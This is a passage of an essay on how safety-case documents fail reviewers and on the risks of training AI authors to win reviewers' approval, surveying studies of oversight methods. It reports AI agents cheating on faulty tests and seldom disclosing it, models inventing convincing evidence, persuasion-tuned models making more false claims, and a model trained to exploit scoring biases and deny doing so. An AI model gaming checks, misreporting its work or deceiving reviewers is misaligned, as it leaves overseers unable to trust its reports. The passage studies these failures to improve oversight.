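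A diligent reader could have stopped the Nimrod safety case, because BAE's reports included the open hazards. Careful reading would have helped less with the 737 MAX, because the reviewers lacked a full account of MCAS and had to know enough to ask for one. The 737 MAX also shows that replacing safety cases with compliance documents does not solve the problem.

### Why weak documents pass

In 2008, Tim Kelly of the University of York, who had helped develop Goal Structuring Notation, published an article called *Are Safety Cases Working?* Haddon-Cave thought that it should be compulsory reading for people who sell safety cases. Kelly described seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority summarizes:

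- **The apologetic safety case.** The authors start after the design is final, so they explain its faults away instead of getting them fixed.
- **The document-centric view.** The aim becomes to produce a document, whether or not anyone has worked out what makes the system safe.
- **The approximation to the truth.** A diagram claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a hazard log that gives a messier picture.
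- **The prescriptive safety case.** The authors work through a standard clause by clause, or reuse a structure that passed before, until every case looks the same.
- **Shelf-ware.** Nobody opens the safety case again after its acceptance.
- **The imbalance of skills.** The organization has people who can write a safety case but not enough who can challenge one.
- **The illusion of pictures.** Large, colorful diagrams make authors and readers overconfident.

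Inspectors in other industries use the same list. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, lists the Nimrod shortcomings and traps in an appendix to its guidance on safety cases.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more fundamental criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Her concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will mostly look for signs that it is. On an engineering mailing list, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarized a further step in her argument, that the regulator comes to share the mindset of the people who wrote the safety case instead of acting as their adversary.

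Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, replied by asking why confirmation bias, if it was such a problem, did not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. Five years later, the 737 MAX panel reported undue pressure on Boeing employees with similar approval authority. Employer pressure differs from confirmation bias, but the finding makes civil aviation a less convincing counterexample.

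Defenders of safety cases argue that writing down the reasons for believing a system safe helps counter confirmation bias, because other people can then challenge those reasons. A contributor to the same mailing list made this argument in *Measurement + Control*, but conceded that many teams write the argument only after finishing the system. Each example therefore weakens the excuse that this is "not proper use of safety cases". Both sides may be right, since an explicit argument helps readers who are looking for gaps but may reassure other readers. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep the bias out of a safety case.

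Rae and Alexander (2017) later named the wider problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. They use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance, which they found in past accidents and in everyday safety work. An activity that would give the same favourable result for a safe system and an unsafe one has a likelihood ratio of 1, however much work goes into it. The English-only test of Larch's filter was this kind of activity with respect to other languages.

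Rae had earlier suggested finding such activities by asking which activities or tests would reveal the problem if the system lacked the properties it needs. Bishop (2014) quotes Rae's message in *Safety Cases* and adds that Britain's nuclear regulators require checks, by people independent of the supplier, that could in principle disprove the safety claim. A reviewer can ask Rae's question about each item of evidence. An author who has no answer may have produced the evidence only to fill a place in the argument.

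In 2019, Rae and David Provan drew a related distinction between "safety work", what organizations do in the name of safety, and "the safety of work", whether people are protected from harm. The four years spent on the Nimrod safety case were safety work, and would have made the aircraft safer only if somebody had then changed the design or stopped using the duct in flight.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

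The fullest reply to Leveson comes from Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime as a regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts her point about confirmation bias and says that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason. He thinks she relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he calls "a seriously flawed safety case model", and adds that established regimes had already adopted most of her recommendations.

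This is a reasonable defense of safety cases where the regulator is strong, but the benefit then depends on the reviewer. QinetiQ was nominally the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, so its signature would have satisfied a rule requiring one.

There is little evidence about how safety cases affect accident rates. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. However, the data he points to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they cannot show whether accident rates changed when it was introduced.

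By contrast, Zotov (2021) says in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that major accidents stopped recurring in the North Sea after Britain required safety cases offshore. Britain introduced the requirement after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Zotov cites an estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a risk management firm, that the accidents avoided would have cost more than twice as much as the safety cases and the resulting engineering work.

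That estimate assumes that accidents would otherwise have continued at their historical rate. But Piper Alpha frightened the whole industry, so companies might have improved without safety cases. Disasters are also rare enough that a decade without one could be luck. An industry that averages one every ten years has a 37% chance of getting through a given decade without one, even if nothing improves.

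There is better evidence that preparing a safety case helps the company that prepares it. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy, which found good support for the view that the British regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organizations had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These are mostly reports of perceived benefits, and they concern the work of preparing a safety case. A company gains little from that work if it has "outsourced its thinking", as Haddon-Cave wrote of the Nimrod project team. None of this evidence measures how much more likely reviewers are to accept a sound case than an unsound one.

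### Warning signs in a document

The Nimrod and 737 MAX documents had weaknesses that a reviewer can look for in other safety documents. None of these weaknesses proves a safety case unsound, but each justifies a further check. The checks are more useful than the weaknesses themselves, because an author who knows what reviewers look for can easily delete the words "further work" and leave the work undone.

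| Warning sign | What to check | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards are still open, unclassified or awaiting "further work" at sign-off. | Count them, and trace the most severe to their evidence. | BAE left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open. |
| An open hazard becomes acceptable between versions. | Ask what new analysis or design change justified the rating. | The Nimrod project team rated the duct fire hazard "Tolerable". |
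| The argument relies on a safeguard but cites no inspection or test of it. | Have someone look at the safeguard or test it. | The Nimrod's equipment bay had no fire suppression. |
| A failure rate has no operating records behind it. | Compare it with maintenance or incident logs. | Nimrod fuel couplings leaked far more often than the authors claimed. |
| The authors describe how people use the system but name no users as contributors. | Ask users whether the description is right. | Nimrod crews used the hot-air duct throughout the flight. |
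| A long safe record carries much of the argument. | Find out whether the design or its use changed during that time. | The Nimrod's 30 years included new refueling equipment and heavier use. |
| Reviewers have signed but left no questions or objections. | Ask each one what they read and what they challenged. | QinetiQ signed off without reading BAE's reports. |
| Several documents each describe part of a critical function. | Ask for one analysis of the whole function, including what happens when an input is wrong. | Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a whole. |
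| Safety depends on a person reacting in time. | Ask for response times from realistic tests with typical users. | Boeing made faulty assumptions about pilots' response times. |

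## What happens when AI writers are tuned for approval

The Nimrod safety case took four years to write. A language model can draft a document of that length in minutes, and the FAA has remarked that the documents supporting certification "can also be auto generated". In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote this remark and ask whether there is any science behind it. They found 14 works on using language models with assurance cases, which include safety cases. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six generating defeaters, and four translating arguments into a formal language, with some works proposing more than one of these.

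Only eight of the works reported testing whether the idea worked. Four quizzed a model about notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals on the internet, and someone can know the notation perfectly without knowing whether an aircraft is safe.

Six studies checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had found. But the examples in these studies were older than the models, so the models may have been repeating their training data. The examples were also small academic illustrations that left out much of what real certification requires. The remaining kind of study compared models or prompts with one another, which can't show whether the best one is good enough.

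Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that "generalizes to full safety arguments for any domain". They also doubted that companies would save much, because a model mostly saves typing, and the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking. Supervising a model's draft is a different job from writing one, and nobody had measured how well people supervise such drafts.

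This verdict applies to the studies, which used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Current models may well be able to write a competent safety argument, but showing that they can would take a better test than a quiz or a comparison with a published example.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is more cautious than the quoted remark suggests. It warns that AI-generated content can be inaccurate, misleading or entirely false, and holds companies responsible for their compliance documents however they produce them. The FAA thinks a single AI system might eventually read everything about an aircraft and find gaps between the reports. Such a system might have noticed that no Boeing document evaluated MCAS as a whole, though it could not have supplied what Boeing left out.

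### Newer tests on assurance cases

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren et al., August 2026) reports the largest recent test, in which a model wrote 70 assurance cases to support a wildfire monitoring system's compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) referred to a source document. The researchers say this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The percentage would also make a poor reward, because a model can attach a file name to anything.

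The same study includes a comparison of a human judge and an AI judge. Two other models had to decide whether one statement supported another, and software highlighted the words that influenced each decision. One model was right 83% to 88% of the time, while the other did little better than guessing. The product's owner rated the highlights on a five-point scale and gave the better model about 3 and the worse one about 2. The AI judge gave both between 3.2 and 3.4. The owner is a co-author of the study and rated only 60 examples, so the human scores are not a firm standard.

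AI reviewers of whole assurance cases have had similar trouble. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write a total of 960 reviews of four human-written cases. The models' average ratings were close together, but their individual ratings agreed about as often as they would by chance. The models sometimes missed claims explicitly marked as undeveloped. One complained that a claim about an infusion pump had no evidence, although the evidence was in the diagram. The models also objected to references to outside documents, which the researchers had not been able to give them. All four models are now out of date, and there was no agreed verdict on the cases, so the results can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

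*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2025) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed AI-written defeaters and agreed little about their quality. A developer who trained a model on one expert's ratings might get defeaters that the other would rate poorly.

Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, reports in his 2025 talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, that he asked Google's Gemini to translate 285 real claims into a simple logical form. Gemini changed or lost the meaning of 13% of them, often by dropping a qualifier. For example, dropping "in English" from a claim about Larch's filter would extend the claim beyond what was tested.

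Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in a project report. He then estimated the total number of defeaters with a method biologists use to count fish. If two independent catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish appear in both, the lake holds about n₁ × n₂ / m. The overall list had 40 defeaters, and the estimated total was about 70. Bloomfield called this estimate speculative, and it is probably too low because models with similar training tend to find the same defeaters, which increases m. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, although they did find the general class it belonged to.

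Twice in the talk, Bloomfield asks why he preferred the "worse" safety report, but he doesn't answer the question in his slides. If someone with decades of experience can prefer the worse of two reports, approval can differ from soundness even when no one has optimized for approval. A model trained on such preferences would produce more reports like the worse one.

### Training on human approval

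Wen and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of training in 2024, using questions and computer programs instead of safety cases. In the question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

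The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check the evaluators' verdicts on each model's work against them, both before and after training. In the question-answering task, they tried two rewards, one that imitated human verdicts on similar arguments and one based on the general preferences of chatbot users.

For programming, the researchers first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. This closely resembles training an author on the verdicts of a reviewer who makes a few routine checks.

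In all three setups, training increased human approval, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how often the model was right.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
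| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

The third column is the false acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on the problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column is the highest likelihood ratio of acceptance that this rate allows. After training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, so even if they had accepted every correct one, the ratio would have been only 1 / 0.479, or 2.1. The true ratios must be lower, because the evaluators also rejected some correct work. The error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

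The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs than the original model's, spending longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, which played no part in its training. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator's own tests found faults only in the original model's program. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so the evaluators relied more on testing and less on reading.

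In the question-answering task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

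Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, since the same training method improved the models when the reward was accurate.

The researchers tried to detect deliberate deception with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On the approval-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. A similar, earlier probe had an area under the curve of 0.993 for a model that its developers had purposely trained to write flawed code.

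The models in this study had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the exact percentages are out of date. But the pattern has appeared since, including in a 2026 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained a model against an AI judge of mathematics.

### Optimizing to win an audience

Two studies from 2025 measured what happens to accuracy when developers optimize models to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Language models tried to change participants' minds about one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. According to the July 2025 preprint, the researchers used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated well with those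 of professional fact-checkers.

One of their methods resembles choosing the best of 16 drafts. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open-weight Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, it increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points, possibly because their replies varied less, so choosing among them made less difference.

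Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence had a greater effect on accuracy. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction raised the number of checkable claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and tuning produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A participant in one of these most persuasive conversations saw six or seven inaccurate claims, while the average participant saw about one.

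The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The number of claims mattered much more, and accuracy seems to have fallen as a by-product. Not every kind of tuning reduces accuracy. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate by 4.9 points, but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

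In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated customers, voters or users, all played by another language model, chose between them, and the training reinforced the message most of them preferred. A separate model then checked the results for deception and other harms.

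The study's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the results show that these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 14.0% rise improved the model's win rate by 5.9 points. Deceptive pitches were also rare. Their share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 in a test set of 1,024.

The change was much larger on social media. Qwen's win rate there rose by 7.5 points, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, the only decrease in ten combinations of model and harm. The increases in deception were usually small in absolute terms.

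Many of the false statements were minor embellishments. The description of a watch case did not mention its material, but the trained model wrote that it was silicone. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model wrote 80 in its post. The models made these errors even though the researchers had told them to remain truthful.

El and Zou also showed human participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the original version of Llama and one from the trained version. The participants preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), even though it had been tuned against simulated customers. Similarly, a developer who tunes safety cases against an AI reviewer could make them more appealing to human reviewers without training on those reviewers' verdicts.

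### Safety reviewers have more time and better evidence

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of safety reviewers, who work under much better conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that each member of a review team first read the case independently, check the literature it cites and develop counter cases, which nobody could do in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators of different ability, so their results do not show how much of the effect would remain with experts. The rise of 18 to 24 percentage points in false acceptance is therefore not an estimate of the effect on safety case reviews.

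However, the advantage in time is smaller than it looks. According to Yu and colleagues, a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer with a month (about 160 working hours) could give each document about 24 minutes. Yu and colleagues also cite Tim Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to dig the argument out of a large document may end up reviewing its presentation instead.

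Invented details like the silicone watch case should be the easiest problem to catch in a safety case, because a reviewer who has the test report can compare it with the text. False claims like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations would also be easier for a reviewer to find than for the study's participants, who were chatting about politics and had little reason to look anything up.

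Growth in the number of claims is harder to deal with. Suppose one critical claim is false, and a reviewer has time to check 20 claims, chosen at random. The reviewer has a 40% chance of checking the critical claim in a case with 50 claims, but only a 10% chance in a case with 200. An experienced reviewer will choose better than at random, but extra claims still make the choice harder.

The programming result is the most worrying for safety reviewers, because the students could check the evidence themselves. They ran the programs and still misjudged them, because training had favored programs that pass the simple tests people tend to write. Suppose Larch's reviewers always ask how many attacks got past the filter but seldom ask which languages the attackers used. A model trained on their verdicts would report the number of attacks clearly, but its training would not reward it for mentioning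 the languages. Experts make better checks than students, but a model can still adapt to expert checks if they are predictable.

AI reviewers may be a poor substitute for these experts, even if developers are tempted to use them. In *BadScientist*, a 2025 experiment on scientific peer review, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, often after voicing concerns. A safety regulator can often demand the raw data, which journal reviewers seldom see, but this access helps only if the regulator uses it.

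## What to reward an AI author for, and what to make it hand over

A developer who sets up an AI author has to choose what to reward it for and which documents it must submit with the safety case. Reviewer acceptance is the easiest signal to collect, but in Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correctness worked much better than rewarding approval. A safety case has no answer key, so the developer must instead reward a proxy for soundness, such as arguments that a weaker checker can follow, calibrated confidence in each claim, or disclosure of defeaters. Researchers have tried all of these in some form, but on mathematics, question answering and programming rather than on safety cases.

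### Arguments a weaker checker can follow

Even rewarding an AI for correctness can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes than before.

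The researchers' remedy was prover-verifier training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They train the prover on other problems, in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
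3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover reveals which errors the verifier misses, so the next verifier can learn from them. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People who took no part in the training became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors had grown subtler, but this last result came from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

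Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is close to rewarding acceptance. They stopped each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Retraining generally made the verifier harder to fool, but a similar pilot study found no significant improvement in people's accuracy.

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. A developer should therefore be wary of using a copy of the author to check its work.

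Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy in the original work at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. They avoided this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The solutions were correct 57.0% of the time before rewriting and 56.9% after, while a prover trained in roughly the original way was correct 22.3% of the time. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

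Prover-verifier exchanges can also happen without training, while a model answers a question. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that this worked well in chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover. A verifier that knows little about a system will soon run out of useful questions.

An AI author can game a reward for legibility by including only steps that are easy to check and omitting a difficult one, such as whether Larch's filter works in other languages. Prover-verifier training would penalize this omission only if the developer already knew that the safety case was unsound.

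### Calibrated confidence

An author is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true. Calibrated confidence would help reviewers decide which claims to check first. But if a developer rewards calibration alone, a model can be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating near-zero confidence in them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model's accuracy fell to almost zero when it was trained with two such rewards.

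Adding a point for each correct answer solves the problem only if the penalty for miscalibration is small enough. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and k is the weight of the penalty:

- Reward for a right answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²
- Reward for a wrong answer: −kc²

A model with a chance p of being right does best by stating confidence c = p, which earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

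| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |

With k = 2, the model does better by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues observed this on questions after removing some of the source documents. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, k = 2 reduced accuracy on the hardest questions from 21% to 10%, while k = 1 made little difference. With k = 2, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another.

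The author of a safety case also chooses which claims to make, so even with k = 1 it could earn extra reward by adding claims that are certain to be true, such as that Larch has a website. The developer should therefore score a fixed list of claims, and these must be claims it can check later. It can check a prediction about the next 2,000 attacks, but not a claim that the annual risk of disaster is one in ten million.

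### Disclosure and confessions

Models that cheat often don't disclose it. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. Three other models cheated in 65% to 86% of their attempts. They recognized the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

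*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar difference across 44 model versions. An estimated 83% of final reports mentioned the contradiction when the agent had not cheated, against 51% when it had. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on realistic work and found that some models often reported following a rule they had just broken. One did so in 12 of 20 violations.

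A developer could reward the author for each defeater it discloses. This encourages the author to look for doubts, but also to pad the list with trivial ones, and it may still gain by hiding a serious one. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 point and each disclosure 0.2, and disclosing the English-only test would lower the chance of acceptance from 80% to 40%. The author then earns an average of 0.8 points if it hides the test and 0.6 if it discloses it.

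In OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions", a model first gives its answer, which a scorer rewards in the usual way. The model then writes a separate confession of anything it did wrong, and a second reward depends only on whether the confession is honest. Admitting a fault therefore does not reduce the reward for the answer. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report in *Split Personality Training* that the confessions seldom missed misbehavior.

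Rewarding an AI author for confessing faults in its safety case has two weaknesses. Training may teach the author to confess only the faults that the scorer can detect. And if reviewers reject cases because of confessions and the developer then trains the author on those rejections, the reward for confessing is no longer separate from the reward for getting a case approved.

A related method needs little training data. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. They then gave it secret tasks, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep them confidential. The original model always denied having a secret task, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed falsely. But the trained model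 still carried out the tasks about as often as the original. It revealed more when questioning began with a multiple-choice question. So a reviewer might learn more by asking an AI author whether it left out any failed test than by inviting general comments.

Dietz and colleagues put the honesty training into a small add-on that stays switched off while the model works, so it cannot affect the answer. They then switch it on and have the model review what it wrote. They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in its scoring and to deny doing so. With the add-on, the model flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited these biases and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% and cleared 98.3%. A response that didn't exploit the biases was thus 28 times as likely to be cleared as one that did when the add-on was used,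 but 1.8 times as likely when the ordinary model did the review.

These methods can reveal only what the model has some internal record of, so an author that never considered other languages cannot disclose that it left them out. Further training may also make the author less honest. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, so a developer should test disclosure again whenever it retrains the author.

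### Four documents to require

Whatever an AI author is rewarded for, a reviewer can require documents that make selective arguments easier to detect. The first is a test plan, written before the argument, that specifies what evidence to collect. For Larch, it would state how many attacks to run, which languages to use, what counts as a breach and how many breaches the company expects. The company would then have to report every result.

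In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) committed a protocol before each of 17 experiments on AI agents. Each protocol fixed the design, sample size, main outcome and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each result. Later amendments are dated and give a reason. A company that did the same could still commit itself to a bad test, so reviewers should see the plan before testing begins.

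The second document is a log of all drafts and rejected versions. A reviewer could use it to check whether the company wrote three drafts of Larch's case or a thousand, and whether the words "in English" were dropped along the way. Software should keep the log, because agents' own reports are unreliable. The reviewer who gives the final verdict should probably not read it first, since the AI judge in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment gave inflated scores when it had seen earlier drafts. Another reviewer can read the log and report any missing qualifications or test results.

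The author should also submit a short list of the strongest reasons against its top claim. Bloomfield warns that almost anything might be a defeater, and that long AI-written lists can obscure the important ones. Five reasons, each with a test that could settle it, would be more useful than 50. The author may choose objections it can easily answer, so reviewers should write their own list before they read the author's. If the author's list lacks a serious objection the reviewers found quickly, they should examine the rest of the case more closely.

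Finally, the author should state what would make the case invalid. Larch's statement might name a successful attack in any language, theft of the model's files, or an update to the filter. Someone must watch for each condition, or the author could meet the requirement by listing events that nobody would notice.

### A safety case or a risk report?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objects to asking for a safety case at all. He thinks writing one would harm researchers' judgment by putting them in "the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He also doubts that companies will manage to make strong safety cases for highly capable models in the next few years. He would instead have companies write risk reports that set out the evidence of danger as well as safety. Haddon-Cave's "risk case" had a similar purpose.

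A reader of Redwood Research's blog replied that the label would make little difference, because writers who are unwilling to discuss extreme dangers in a safety case would be just as unwilling in a risk report. This is probably right if the same managers want the same model released. A model trained to win reviewers' acceptance would likewise learn to write whatever kind of risk report they accept.

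Wording may matter more for an AI author than for a human one, though. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to their programming tasks, saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 attempts. That sentence settled a conflict between instructions, which a new title would not do. But a developer can easily test the effect of a new title by giving an author the same evidence under both titles and comparing how many known weaknesses each document mentions.

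### Understanding gained by struggling

People can learn from writing a safety document themselves, whatever it is called. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says that thinking about safety cases improved his understanding of AI risk. For example, it drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

In a 2025 talk, Bloomfield distinguished two kinds of struggle in producing a good safety case. One kind helps, because working through a hard problem teaches people how the system can fail. The other kind, such as dealing with a mass of complicated documents, only gets in the way. Automation can usefully remove the second kind, but it may remove the first as well. British nuclear regulators treat a safety case partly as a way for an operator to show that it understands its plant, and a company that submits an AI-written case may have nobody who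 understands the plant.

Bloomfield suggests that engineers could build understanding by using a model to search for defeaters, but he also found the process "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can displace actual thinking. These are an experienced engineer's observations, and he calls for experiments that measure AI's effect on understanding separately from its effect on efficiency. In the meantime, a reviewer can ask the engineers responsible for a system to explain its main hazards without looking at the document.

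### Which examples to show the author

Vaid's experiments are a reason to be careful about showing a new AI author safety cases that reviewers have already accepted, which developers will be tempted to do. His agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. In some experiments, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected.

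Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Even without an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Marking the bad examples as bad did not solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance than after. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated when it labeled the cheat as accepted.

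The habit also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, against 32% of those who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session for each safety case is therefore an easy precaution.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the rule against cheating was much clearer than the line between a sound safety case and an unsound one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But several other models readily copied the cheats they saw, so a developer should check accepted safety cases for soundness before using them as examples. If reviewers once accepted a filter that its developer had tested only in English, the next author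 could learn from that case both the shortcut and that it had worked. The developer should also keep the log of rejected drafts away from the author.

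## Training an AI advocate against an AI critic

A developer who cannot score a safety case directly can train an AI critic to attack it and reward both the advocate and the critic for persuading the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions that people cannot judge unaided. The hope is that the critic will expose flaws the judge would miss, so the advocate does best by leaving none. Experiments so far have used images, reading comprehension, mathematics and programming problems instead of safety cases.

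### The rules of the game

In the original game, two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum. Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Larch's advocate claims that the filter stops nearly all requests for help with chemical weapons. The critic replies that everyone hired to attack the filter wrote in English. The advocate answers that the filter first translates each request into English, and the critic objects that the translation often fails on slang. Each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it by running one test. The critic needs to find only one flaw that matters,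 so the judge doesn't have to study the rest of the case.

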